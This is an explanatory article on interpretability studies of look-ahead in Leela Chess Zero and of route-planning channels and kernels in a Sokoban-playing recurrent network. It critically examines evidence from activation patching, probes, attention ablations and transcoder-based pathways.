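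A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, then finds the third move's source square by comparing all the vectors with the one on the move's landing square. It should pick d4. The researchers trained a separate pair of probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

Accuracy on the landing square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. *U* and *V* together have 49,152 weights, far more than Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probe, but the low score on the random copy shows that most of the accuracy comes from what Leela learned. Sandmann and colleagues obtained 23,601 puzzles using the same selection criteria, and their probes reached 90%.

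The 92% figure depends on the puzzles, each of which has a single best line that Leela can follow to the end, with a reply that even a weak network finds. No probe could predict the third move so well in positions where the next moves are less certain.

The probe results also do not show that Leela uses the information the probe decodes. Jenner told Filan that removing the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but random changes do about as much harm. He and his colleagues had not shown that adding a vector from the probe could make Leela choose a different move. He said he would be wary of any claim about how the network works based on the probe alone. The patching and ablation results do show cause and effect, but connecting them with future moves requires an argument. The case for look-ahead therefore depends on combining the two kinds of evidence.

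### A notation for longer lines

The evidence so far concerns the third move. Cruz used the same network to test how much further Leela looks and found that this depends on which moves in a line share a landing square. He labels each line with one digit per move. The first landing square gets the digit 1, each new landing square gets the next digit, and a repeated square keeps its digit. The line with the knight on g6, the pawn capture on g6 and the rook on h4 is therefore a 112. If the opponent had replied on a square other than g6 or h4, it would be a 123. An M in front marks lines that end in mate and an N marks those that don't, so the example is also an M112.

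Cruz reused the 22,500 puzzles for lines of up to five moves. For seven-move lines, he collected another 2,200. To find that many, he had to relax the filters by allowing puzzles where Little Demon 2 gave the first move a probability of up to 20% and dropping the condition on how obvious the reply was. He considered only groups with at least 50 puzzles.

Patching the landing square of the fifth move lowers the odds of the first move in most groups, but by very different amounts. Cruz found that the amount depends largely on the last three moves. In the table, A, B and C stand for different squares.

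| Last three landing squares | What happens on the board | Five-move example | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves to another square | 11223 | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | 11233 | Barely visible |

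The third move follows the same order, with patching its square having the strongest effect in the 112 puzzles, a weaker one in the 123 puzzles and the weakest in the 122 puzzles. The order holds only roughly for the seventh move. Cruz concludes that Leela probably handles the third, fifth and seventh moves with similar mechanisms. This would make sense for a network with limited capacity, since a mechanism that links a sacrifice to its follow-up can be used at several points in a line. However, Cruz derived the rule from the same patching results that support it and has not tested it on new puzzles. The effect in the last row may also be weak simply because capturing a piece that has just arrived is often an obvious move, which a network might find without much look-ahead.

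In lines of the form 1123456, the first two moves are an exchange on one square and each later move lands on a new square. A probe identifies the landing squares in these lines less accurately the further ahead the move is. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, it does only slightly better than a probe on a network with random weights. Patching the seventh move's landing square has a small but measurable effect. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of how far Leela can look ahead.

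Leela may look slightly further ahead than these results suggest. Cruz required Leela to give at least 50% to the first three moves of a seven-move line, but not to the later ones. In some puzzles Leela might have ranked a different seventh move higher, in which case the probe and the patch targeted the wrong square. However, the seventh-move signal is weak and comes from a small set of loosely filtered puzzles, so the evidence for look-ahead at that depth is much weaker than for the fifth move.

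### Which heads respond to which lines

The attention head L12H12 is more specialised than the 2024 results suggested. Cruz found that patching it has a large effect in "112" puzzles, where the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one. In these puzzles, patching lowers the log odds of the correct move by an average of 0.73. The effect is smaller in other puzzles. In "111" puzzles, where all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more than L12H12. No single head stands out in "122" puzzles, where only the second and third moves share a square, or in "123" puzzles, where all three squares are different.

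In longer lines, L12H12 also carries information from the landing squares of moves further ahead. In 11223 puzzles, it links the fifth move's landing square directly to that of the first move, and also to that of the third. In a few seven-move groups, it has a small effect on the link between the seventh move and the first. It responds most to lines in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, whether at the start of the line or later. When a line contains two such captures, the later one often takes precedence.

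Cruz's rule has exceptions. Under it, L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth move in 12334 puzzles, but it carries information from the third. In 12344 puzzles, the head should show some link between the third move and the first, but it seems to do something else entirely. The rule describes a tendency, and the head's full function remains unknown.

Within the 112 group, the link from the third move to the first matters much more when the line ends in mate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, carries information from the third move to the first in certain five-move lines, but it matters more when those lines do not end in mate. A third head, L13H3, has a similar but smaller effect in other five-move lines.

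Because different heads respond to different kinds of line, someone who watched only L12H12 to find the lines Leela is calculating would get a clear signal for a sacrifice that leads to mate, but might miss a quiet line that wins a pawn. Both kinds of line are stored on landing squares, but the connections between those squares differ.

### Source squares and the opponent's replies

Jenner and colleagues found that the important information about a move is mainly on its landing square, for the immediate move as well as the third. For a future rook move from d4 to h4, that means h4 rather than d4. They say they don't know for certain why the two squares differ, since the policy head uses a move's source and landing squares in the same way.

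Cruz checked this by splitting the 112 puzzles according to how the source squares relate to the landing squares, for example whether a piece starts from a square that another move uses. The patching results hardly differed between the groups, and patching the source squares themselves had a negligible effect. He then left source squares out of his remaining analysis. The pieces on those squares still matter to the choice of move, since a rook has to be on d4 before it can go to h4, but the network seems to have learned to gather the information it needs about that move on h4.

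Patching also shows no clear separate effect for the landing squares of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) in any of Cruz's groups when these squares differ from those of the player's moves. Probes, however, can read them with high accuracy. In 12345 puzzles, accuracy for both the opponent's and the player's moves generally peaks at layer 13. The opponent's fourth move is harder to read than the player's fifth, even though it comes sooner. The probe also predicts the first two moves fairly well on a network with random weights, so part of its accuracy on the opponent's first reply does not come from Leela's training.

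Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons why information about a reply can be read from the network but has so little effect. First, the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, which the researchers chose partly for that reason. If many parts of the network can work out that a pawn will take the knight, overwriting one copy of that information will do little harm. Second, the test measures a fall in the odds of the knight move, which losing this information would not cause. If patching removes the information that the pawn can capture on g6, the network will rate the knight move no lower than before, and may even rate it higher, because the best answer to it has disappeared.

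The second reason suggests a different experiment, in which an altered position gives the opponent a stronger reply or changes which reply is best. Jenner mentions in the online summary, but not in the paper, that one of Leela's heads seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves. For now, the causal evidence covers the player's moves in a line and the evidence for the opponent's moves comes from probes, so researchers can't yet reconstruct a whole line from the squares where patching has an effect.

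### Look-ahead or stored patterns

Cruz writes that his results can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A commenter on the summary by Jenner and colleagues had earlier discussed this doubt, using the knight move to g6 as an example.

Suppose that Leela has learned to favor this knight move when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. With more training, it learns exceptions. The move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had stored the pattern with all its exceptions would need information about whether the rook can use h4. Overwriting the h4 vector would remove that information and lower the odds of the knight move, as happened in the patching experiment. This would happen even if the network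 never followed the line move by move.

The commenter distinguished looking ahead from storing patterns by how far the ability generalises. A network that looks ahead could combine moves it had learned separately to handle a tactic missing from its training games, whereas one that stores patterns would fail. The commenter proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, while leaving one type of mate out of the examples for the second task only. A network that looks ahead could still recognise that mate by using its own move predictions to reach the final position.

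Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A network might learn the knight trick for these exact squares, for the mirrored position as well, or it might learn the more general fact that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture on g6. Each step covers more positions, and enough steps lead to a general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. He also doubted that the proposed test would separate the two views, because both predictions would use the same layers, and a narrow type of mate might carry over from one task to the other without look-ahead. Nobody in the exchange ran the test.

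Cruz's findings give some support to Jenner's middle position. L12H12 responds to the same pattern of squares at different points in a line and in many positions, so it does more than recognise one stored tactic. But a single general look-ahead procedure should not depend so heavily on whether the opponent captures on a particular square or whether the line ends in mate. A set of mechanisms, each covering a wide family of tactics, would fit both observations.

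Even if Leela looks ahead, the order in which it considers moves is unknown. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook mate on h4, and then look for a first move that prepares it. Or it might take several possible first moves, find a good follow-up to each, and use the follow-ups to judge them. His experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities because they examine only the line that Leela chooses. If Leela works in the second way, its activations should also contain the follow-ups to the moves it rejects.

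## Evidence that Leela represents lines it does not choose

The 2024 experiments examined only the squares in the line that Leela goes on to play, so they could not have shown whether it also represents lines it rejects. Jenner and colleagues list this focus on a single line as a limitation.

A rejected line is harder to look for because the Lichess database gives no continuation for it. Cruz used Leela to generate the missing line, by playing the rejected first move and checking which reply and follow-up the network ranks highest.

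### Two first moves with similar odds

Cruz started from all 4,062,423 puzzles in the database. He kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela also had to give at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up. This yields two lines of three moves each: line A, which Leela slightly favours, and line B. Cruz also required one of the two lines to be the puzzle's solution.

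The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, because patching a shared square could affect both lines. Cruz also left out puzzles that end in mate, because Leela seems to work differently when a quick mate is available, even if that mate is not the most likely outcome. As before, the puzzles had to be hard for the weaker network. These conditions left 609 puzzles, or about one in 6,700.

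An altered board that spoiled only line A would favour line B, so Cruz also required each altered board to pass the earlier tests for both first moves. Both moves had to stay legal, and Leela had to rate both much lower. Patching a square then brings in information from a board where neither move works.

He reports two results:

- Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raises the odds of A's first move, and the reverse also holds.
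- Patching the landing square of B's third move often raises the odds of A's first move, and again the reverse holds.

The first result is expected because the policy head uses that square's vector to score B's first move, so damaging the vector lowers B's probability. The second result is more informative because the head does not use the landing square of B's third move to score either first move. The effect must therefore have reached the squares of the first moves through the layers in between.

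The plotted results cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, or 267 of the 609. In the group of 71, which Cruz labels 123425, the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both lines, while the player's four moves land on four other squares. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one best line, which Cruz attributes largely to how Leela splits its probability. The effects seem strongest in groups where the attention head L12H12 also has a strong effect.

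### Probabilities that add up to one

Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines, and that a switch to line A after damage to line B is expected from look-ahead. But the probability of A would rise even if the network never related the two lines, because its probabilities must add up to one.

Let *s*(A) and *s*(B) be the scores that the policy head gives the two first moves, and let *R* stand for the combined weight of all other moves. The softmax gives

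P(A) = e^*s*(A) / ( e^*s*(A) + e^*s*(B) + *R* ),

so the odds of A are e^*s*(A) / ( e^*s*(B) + *R* ). Lowering *s*(B) raises these odds even if *s*(A) stays exactly the same.

The effect can be large. Suppose that moves A and B each have a probability of 45%, all other moves share 10%, and a patch cuts only B's weight, to a fifth of its original value. The weights go from 45, 45 and 10 to 45, 9 and 10, so A's probability rises to 70% and B's falls to 14%. B's log odds fall by 1.61, and A's rise by 1.06. On a plot of A's log odds, this rise would look as if the network had compared B's follow-up with A and changed its output as a result.

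Comparing A with a third move could distinguish the two explanations. For any other legal move C, the ratio P(A)/P(C) equals e^(*s*(A) − *s*(C)), which does not depend on *s*(B). If patching B's third square raised A relative to C, information about line B would have reached the score of A (or of C). If the ratio did not change, the patch would only have weakened B. Cruz plots the log odds of the two rival first moves, which cannot distinguish the explanations.

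The experiment still supports the more modest claim that B's score depends on something stored on the landing square of its third move, because damaging that square lowers B's probability. The simplest reading is that each first move is scored using its own follow-up, and that the two scores are combined only in the softmax. Leela would then represent both lines without passing information between them.

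Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires an evaluation of predicted outcomes. A network with separate scores and a softmax could meet it if each score reflected where its line leads, but not if a score merely rose whenever a familiar follow-up was available. Patching a landing square affects both kinds of score in the same way, so it can't distinguish them.

Average effects also don't show that Leela represents both lines in the same position. Leela could represent only A's follow-up in half of a group's puzzles and only B's in the other half, and patching either third square would still have an effect on average. Cruz notes that the two first moves have clearly different probabilities in half to two thirds of the puzzles, so this is possible. To rule it out, one would have to count the puzzles in which patching each third square has an effect.

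### One attention head and two lines

Another way to look for a second line is to study L12H12, the head that links the landing squares of the first and third moves in many puzzles. Cruz removed its attention entries between the four squares one at a time. The head appeared to link the third move to the first within each line, with little attention between lines A and B. Cruz interprets this as separate processing of the two lines. The problem with averages applies here too.

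Cruz wanted to study puzzles in which the two most likely first moves are both sacrifices that lead to mate on the third move. None of the 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified, so he made some by hand. In one of them, Leela picks neither mating line. L12H12 still attends most to the squares of those two lines, but only weakly. When Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves that Leela had preferred, Leela favoured the mates and L12H12 attended to their squares much more strongly.

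In the first version of this puzzle, Leela shows traces of two lines in a single position and chooses neither. This comes closer to showing unchosen candidates than anything in the averaged data. However, the lines are not fully separate, because the head also links the third move of one mate with the first move of the other. The weak attention also does not establish that the traces affect the output. Cruz made only a few such positions, and he suspects that Leela may never have been trained on positions like them.

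He also found 10 real puzzles in which two different third moves give mate after the same first two moves, so both mates are reasons to play the same first move. Even in the clearest of the 10, L12H12 contributed relatively little.

### A pathway for each move in BT4

Patching whole vectors shows where something useful is stored, but a single square's vector may be used for several moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Lin, Jin and colleagues, breaks the vectors into smaller parts to find which ones each candidate move depends on. The researchers studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. In a single pass, BT4 solves 97% of sampled mate-in-two puzzles and 71% of sampled mate-in-five puzzles.

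They trained a replacement for every MLP and every attention stage in the network. The MLP replacement is a transcoder. It compares a square's vector *x* with 16,384 learned patterns, keeps the 30 strongest matches and sets the rest to zero:

*z* = Top-30( *W*ₑ *x* + *b*ₑ ).

The attention replacement, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), works on the same scale, but each of its features gathers a single number from the other squares. Its value at square *i* is

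*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ ( *w* · *x*ⱼ ),

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention from square *i* to square *j* and *w* is a learned list of weights. A feature in either replacement may have a simple meaning. One marks every square with an enemy knight, and another marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. The replacements are imperfect copies. They account for more than 60% of the variation in each stage's output, which leaves room for computations that no feature captures.

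The researchers build what they call a reasoning pathway for a move. They remove one active feature at a time, record how much the move's probability changes, and keep the features with the largest effects. Then they remove each of these again and draw an arrow from it to any later one that changes by more than 10%. Each move gets its own graph, so a position with three serious candidates gets three graphs.

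The main example is a position in which White can mate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The mate is therefore a strong candidate that the network ranks second.

The queen is safe on h7 because a white bishop on d3 protects it. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting the attention from h7 to d3 in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice the features' contribution lowered it to 0.7%, though this changes the activations much more than simply removing the contribution would. When the researchers copied the feature for a defending rook onto h7, as if a black rook guarded the pawn, the probability fell to 9.32%.

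These interventions show that BT4 works out facts about a move it does not rank first and stores some of them on that move's landing square. They do not show an unchosen line, because the move gives mate and there is no third move to find. In the puzzle with the knight on g6, the researchers found features for the rook's attack on h4 and a feature that carries this information back to g6, but BT4 chooses the knight move there. The case study shows reasons for and against rejected moves themselves, while its clear example of a later move comes from a line the network plays.

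The position with three candidates also puts real numbers on the problem of probabilities that sum to one. When the researchers took White's pawn off g2, the probability of the mate jumped from 28.8 to 91.7%. Their table includes the raw scores:

| Move | Score with the g2 pawn | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 | 3.59 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −2.29 |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −1.42 |

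The mate's score rose, but most of the increase in its probability came from the fall in the other two moves' scores. If the mate's score had stayed at 2.04 while the other two fell, its probability would still have reached about 70%. Lin and colleagues measure each feature's effect by the change in a move's probability, so throughout their pathways an increase could come from a higher score for that move or from lower scores for the others.

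### How separate the pathways are

Lin and colleagues use three measures to test whether separate pathways are the rule. The first, path overlap, compares the 100 most influential features for the two likeliest moves in a position. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two sets, the overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of different features in total:

*O* = |*V*₁ ∩ *V*₂| / |*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂|.

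Each set has 100 features, so an overlap of 7% means that the two moves share about 13 of them. The last column below converts the published averages to numbers of shared features.

| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | About 13 |
| Confident (the top two moves are at least 80 percentage points apart) | 1.63% | About 3 |
| Confused (at most 20 points apart) | 8.39% | About 15 |
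| Same source (one piece makes both moves) | 13.7% | About 24 |
| Randomly drawn features, for comparison | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The other two measures, path cohesion and path coupling, are based on how removing one feature affects another. If removing feature *i* changes a later feature *j* from *a*ⱼ to *a*ⱼ′, the effect is (*a*ⱼ′ − *a*ⱼ)/*a*ⱼ. Path cohesion is the average effect over pairs of features in the same pathway, and path coupling is the average over pairs with one feature from each pathway. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%, and cohesion is also higher than coupling in the other groups. The researchers conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

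The figures for confident positions are the most striking, but they are the least useful for finding rival moves. In these positions the top two moves are at least 80 percentage points apart, so the second cannot have more than 10%. The researchers say they mainly study moves above 25%, because noise affects the pathways of less likely moves more. A low overlap in confident positions may therefore mean only that the network has a pathway for its choice and almost nothing for the other move.

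Confused positions are a better test, and the overlap there is still low, at 8.39%. Even that figure may be inflated, because move probabilities must sum to one. When moves A and B have similar probabilities, removing a feature that supports only B also changes the probability of A. If the ranking counts increases and decreases alike, that feature can enter both sets even though it does not contribute to A's score. The true overlap could then be smaller, and the higher figure for confused positions would not be evidence that the network compares the two moves there.

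Location may account for some of the separation. The paper labels each feature with the square where it is active. If the overlap measure counts the same feature on two squares as two features, moves that land on different squares will have little overlap, even when the network evaluates them in the same way. The higher overlap for moves by the same piece is consistent with this, since those moves share a source square. Cohesion may also come partly from selection, because features that strongly affect the same move are likely to be on the same few squares and to influence one another there.

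The measures support the view that Leela stores information about rival first moves separately. They provide little evidence about how far ahead it looks, since a pathway can consist entirely of facts about the current board.

### Source squares in the two networks

Lin and colleagues also tracked where the influential features are. For each layer, they added up the effects of the features on every square and calculated the share that falls on the source and landing squares of the move:

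share = ( *E*(source) + *E*(landing) ) / Σ *E*(square).

This share rises from layer to layer across 1,000 random positions, measured for the most likely move in each. For the most influential features, it is close to 1 by the last layer. The entropy of the effects across the board falls over the same layers, which means the effects become concentrated on fewer squares.

This result is compatible with Cruz's finding that patching source squares in the older network had a negligible effect, although the two seem to conflict. The share adds the source and landing squares together, so it could approach 1 even if the landing square supplied most of it. It also covers only the move BT4 is about to make, whereas Cruz mostly studied later moves. Near the end of the network, the policy head partly forces the result, because it computes a move's score from the vectors of those two squares alone.

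Patching and feature removal also detect different things. If a rook stands on d4 in both the real board and the altered one, the d4 vector may be similar in both runs, so patching it would change little. Removing the feature that marks the rook would be far more disruptive. A source square could therefore hold information that the move needs but patching rarely reveals.

Two features in the last layer suggest that a difference between landing and source squares remains. One marks the landing square of the most likely move, and it is right 99.2% of the time when active and covers 78.7% of cases. The other, for source squares, is right 88.0% of the time but covers only 1.7% of cases. This comparison proves little, because BT4 may spread information about source squares over many features. However, a landing square would be easier to recognise for someone looking for candidates.

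### Puzzles solved in the middle layers

Leela sometimes ranks the winning move first in a middle layer but ultimately chooses a different move. By applying the policy head after each layer, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 examples, which they call forgotten puzzles. The same basic filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, so forgotten puzzles are common among difficult positions.

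In one example, a rook sacrifice on g4 has a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, the second-to-last layer (counting from 0). The final output gives it 12%. Two quieter rook moves, which had less than 8% until layer 12, finish with 40% and 23%. In another position, a queen sacrifice that forces mate falls from 57% to 35.99% in the last layer, just below a pawn move at 36.12%.

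The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one. But when the researchers ran Leela's search, which produces the network's training targets, the winning move received an average of 93.1% of the visits.

If a middle layer ranks the winning move first, that alone does not show that the network represents the rest of the line. Middle layers often favour a move on poor grounds. In a puzzle that Leela eventually solves with a knight sacrifice, a queen check that loses the queen leads after layer 9 with 49%, and a different rook move leads after layer 12 with 52%. Both would appear in a list of the top moves at each layer. They are candidates in the loose sense that the network could play them, but nothing shows that it represented any moves after either one.

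Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three 2024 tests on the forgotten puzzles. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This ensures that Leela can continue the winning line after someone else has started it.

In a forgotten puzzle, the winning move's probability may already be below the 10% limit used to choose altered boards for activation patching, so the researchers instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. They found usable boards for 7,460 puzzles and kept the 5,597 in which the squares being compared were different. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and the effect faded after layer 11, as it does in solved puzzles.

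Removing the one entry in attention head L12H12 that links the third move to the first lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds more than removing the head's other 4,095 entries together. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

A more relevant version of this test measures the move's rank. The researchers took forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the same entry made the move lose first place in 29.9% of them. In the puzzles where this happened, the network's temporary preference for the winning move depended on information from two moves further along.

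Probes identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on networks with random weights also did worse on the forgotten set, so some of the gap may come from the positions themselves. The patching and ablation effects were also somewhat smaller, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute to the winning move's low starting probability. In their examples, even hopeless moves usually keep a probability of 0.2 or 0.3% in the final output, so a move that starts at 6% can fall less than one that starts at 60%.

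This is stronger evidence that Leela represents an unchosen line than Cruz's experiment with two first moves. The line's third move is known and can be read from the activations, and this information affects the probability of a first move that Leela does not play. The sum-to-one objection is also weaker here, because the experiments damage the winning line and measure the effect on the winning move itself, rather than drawing conclusions from a rival move's gain.

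### How the winning move loses

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move is still ranked first after the last attention stage. Only the last MLP remains, and it processes each square separately. The ranking therefore changes in these puzzles without the squares of the two moves exchanging any new information. Attention may have combined the relevant information earlier, but the last MLP only changes what each square contributes to the scores.

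Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play causes the change. They scored every legal move on each king's safety, each side's threats and other parts of the evaluation in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, then weighted the scores by each move's probability after each layer. Early and middle layers tend to favour threats against the opponent, while late layers increasingly favour the player's own safety.

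To test the explanation, the researchers added a direction to the network's activations that reduces the influence of the opponent's threats on its play. With this change at layer 13, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more with the same setting but failed 129 that it had solved before.

The recovery supports the account of safe play, but it is weaker evidence that the activations still contained a complete winning line. The same intervention solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Pushing the network towards aggressive moves will produce some sacrifices whether or not it has computed the moves that follow. The case that a winning line survives in the activations therefore depends on the patching, ablation and probe results.

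Those results concern one line per puzzle, the winning continuation that Leela rejected. The researchers did not look for a follow-up to the quiet move that Leela preferred, so the experiments do not show whether Leela represents both lines at once or prefers the quiet move on general principles, without representing any continuation.

To find the rejected line, the probe must also be given the landing square of the first move. In a solved puzzle, this square comes from Leela's output. In a forgotten puzzle, the output points to a different move, so the researchers take the right square from the puzzle's solution. An observer without the solution could try the landing square of every plausible first move, but the probe would return a third move each time, whether or not Leela represents a line that continues from there, because its softmax always spreads a total probability of 100% over the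 64 squares.

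## How the Sokoban network builds its plan in path channels

In FAR.AI's Sokoban network, an observer can read many planned moves from single channels, without training a probe. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 output channels of the DRC(3,3) by hand in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In a "box right" channel, a strong value on a square means that a box on that square will move right. If no box will move right, the channel can be inactive across the whole board. The probes for Leela, by contrast, always pick out some third move.

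The researchers also studied the convolutional kernels that compute these values. The kernels are the same on every level, so studying them can show how the network builds a route in general, whereas patching and probing show what a network does on particular positions.

### What each channel marks

The researchers sorted the channels into seven groups:

| Group | Channels | What a strong value marks |
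|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave the square |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move, with one channel per direction |
| Next action, on the whole board | 4 | The same move, repeated on every square |
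| Entities | 8 | Targets, and in some channels also boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups contain the 59 path channels, and the other four contain the remaining 37. The box-movement group has three channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. Each direction has several channels partly because each of the three layers keeps its own version of the plan, and partly because some channels hold moves due soon while others hold later ones.

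To read a channel, an observer has to correct for its spatial offset and know its sign, because some channels mark a move with a strongly negative number. L1H17 (channel 17 of layer 1, counting both from 0), for example, marks pushes down this way.

Labels assigned by hand could reflect what the researchers hoped to find, so they tried to predict each channel's values from 17 simple features. Five described the current board, such as where the empty targets are, and 12 described future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real values, which fell to 0.21 with only the five current-board features. For the entity channels, the two figures were 0.77 and 0.71, as expected for channels that mostly describe the present. A correlation of 0.66 leaves much of the variation unexplained, but the researchers regard it as a lower bound because on-or-off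 features cannot capture a plan that builds up gradually or an alternative that the network later rejects.

The box and agent channels together predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. (AUC is the chance that a square where the move will happen has a higher value than a square where it won't.)

### Wiping the stored plan

Wiping the path channels' stored contents cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 path channels. These figures are relative falls, not percentage points. The researchers describe them as drops compared with the original network. They also report a 100% drop for another ablation, which left no levels solved. A fall of 100 percentage points would be impossible, because the intact network solves only 76.6% of the medium-difficulty levels used for these tests. The solve rate would therefore fall to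 about 32% without the path channels' stored contents, 69% without those of the other channels, and 45% without those of the random 37, which are falls of about 44, 8 and 32 percentage points.

The other 37 channels still matter, despite their small effect. They include the eight next-action channels, which control almost every move. The network recomputes these at each step, so wiping their old contents does little harm. Some of the unlabelled channels also seem to matter on harder levels, and the researchers suspect they contain rules of thumb for choosing between moves.

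In another ablation, the researchers replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every step, and the solve rate fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the layers' outputs, the network could not solve any level. Most of the plan therefore passes from one step to the next through the outputs. This is compatible with Bush and colleagues reading plans from the cell state of their own DRC, since the cell state and the outputs look much alike in FAR.AI's network.

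### Editing the channels to change a move

If the labels are right, editing a channel should change the agent's behaviour predictably. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this at 10,000 moments of play by editing activations to change the agent's next action.

| What they edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Both groups | 88.1% |
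| Activations chosen by the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations chosen by the 2024 agent probe | 20.7% |

The two probe scores are higher than the averages of 49% and 7% for the same probes because they are best-case figures. Taufeeque and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that the network often did not follow an edit that would push a box into a position where it would get stuck. They therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked.

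For boxes, the channels do little better than the probe, and the margins of error (2.1 and 2.5 points) overlap. The gain is larger for the agent, probably because a probe is trained only to predict, so it can give weight to channels that correlate with the agent's move but don't influence it. An edit based on the probe would then partly target those channels. The test also included moments when the agent was pushing a box, which lowered the agent channels' score. The comparison is also inexact, since the probe tests used hard levels and the channel tests apparently used medium ones.

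### Starting and extending a route

The kernels that read the picture of the board place the first marks of a route. In the "box right" channels, these kernels respond to a box or the agent a few squares to the left and to a target a few squares to the right, so the first marks appear just to the right of the box and just to the left of the target. In at least one channel, L0H17, the first marks appear only on the squares of the box and the agent.

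Other kernels then lengthen these fragments from both ends. A box pushed right arrives on the next square to the right, so linear plan extension kernels use a "right" mark on one square to strengthen "right" on the square to its right, where the box could continue, and on the square to its left, where the box could have come from. Turn plan extension kernels do the same across directions. For example, a "down" mark strengthens "right" on the square below, where the box could turn, and on the square to the left, from which the box could have been pushed.

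Let *R* and *D* be the values for "right" and "down", with *x* counted from the left and *y* from the top. If one ignores the gates and the similar terms for turns from "up", the new value of *R* on a square is roughly

*R*(*x*, *y*) ← *φ*( *a* [ *R*(*x* − 1, *y*) + *R*(*x* + 1, *y*) ] + *b* [ *D*(*x*, *y* − 1) + *D*(*x* + 1, *y*) ] + *E*(*x*, *y*) − *N*(*x*, *y*) ).

The terms with *a* extend the route in a straight line, and those with *b* add a turn. The first term in each pair works forward and the second works backward. *E* is the input from the picture, *N* collects the negative inputs, and *φ* keeps the result within a fixed range. In the trained network *a* is larger than *b*, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

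Negative inputs stop the route from continuing through a target or a wall. In one example, the "right" kernels spill activation onto the box and target squares, and negative inputs from the picture and the entity channels cancel it.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model, the component of a planning program that predicts the result of each action. The kernels encode where a push takes a box, but the network works on each box separately. Unlike a chess program trying a move, it never represents the whole board after the push.

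The neat pattern in the formula comes from averaging many kernels. When the researchers plotted the individual kernels that link one "box down" channel to another, most did not show it. The formula therefore summarizes what the kernels do together, and no single part of the network computes it.

### A short route, tick by tick

An invented level shows how these steps combine. The agent starts at P, the box is on square 1, and the target is at T. Dots and the other numbers are floor, and # is wall.

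```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  .  .  .  7  #
#  P  1  2  3  4  5  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  6  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  T  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The only solution is to push the box right four times, walk around it to square 7, and push it down twice. The finished plan has "right" on squares 1 to 4 and "down" on squares 5 and 6. The table assumes that each kernel acts once per tick, and it leaves out marks that a wall or the box immediately suppresses.

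| Tick | "Right" on | "Down" on | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | The picture kernels start one fragment at the box and one just before the target. |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | Linear kernels extend the first fragment forward and the second backward. |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | The forward kernel adds 3. A turn kernel adds 4, because a push from there would bring the box to 5. The backward kernel adds 7. |
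| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | The fragments have joined. The backward kernel runs into the wall above 7, which has a negative value. |
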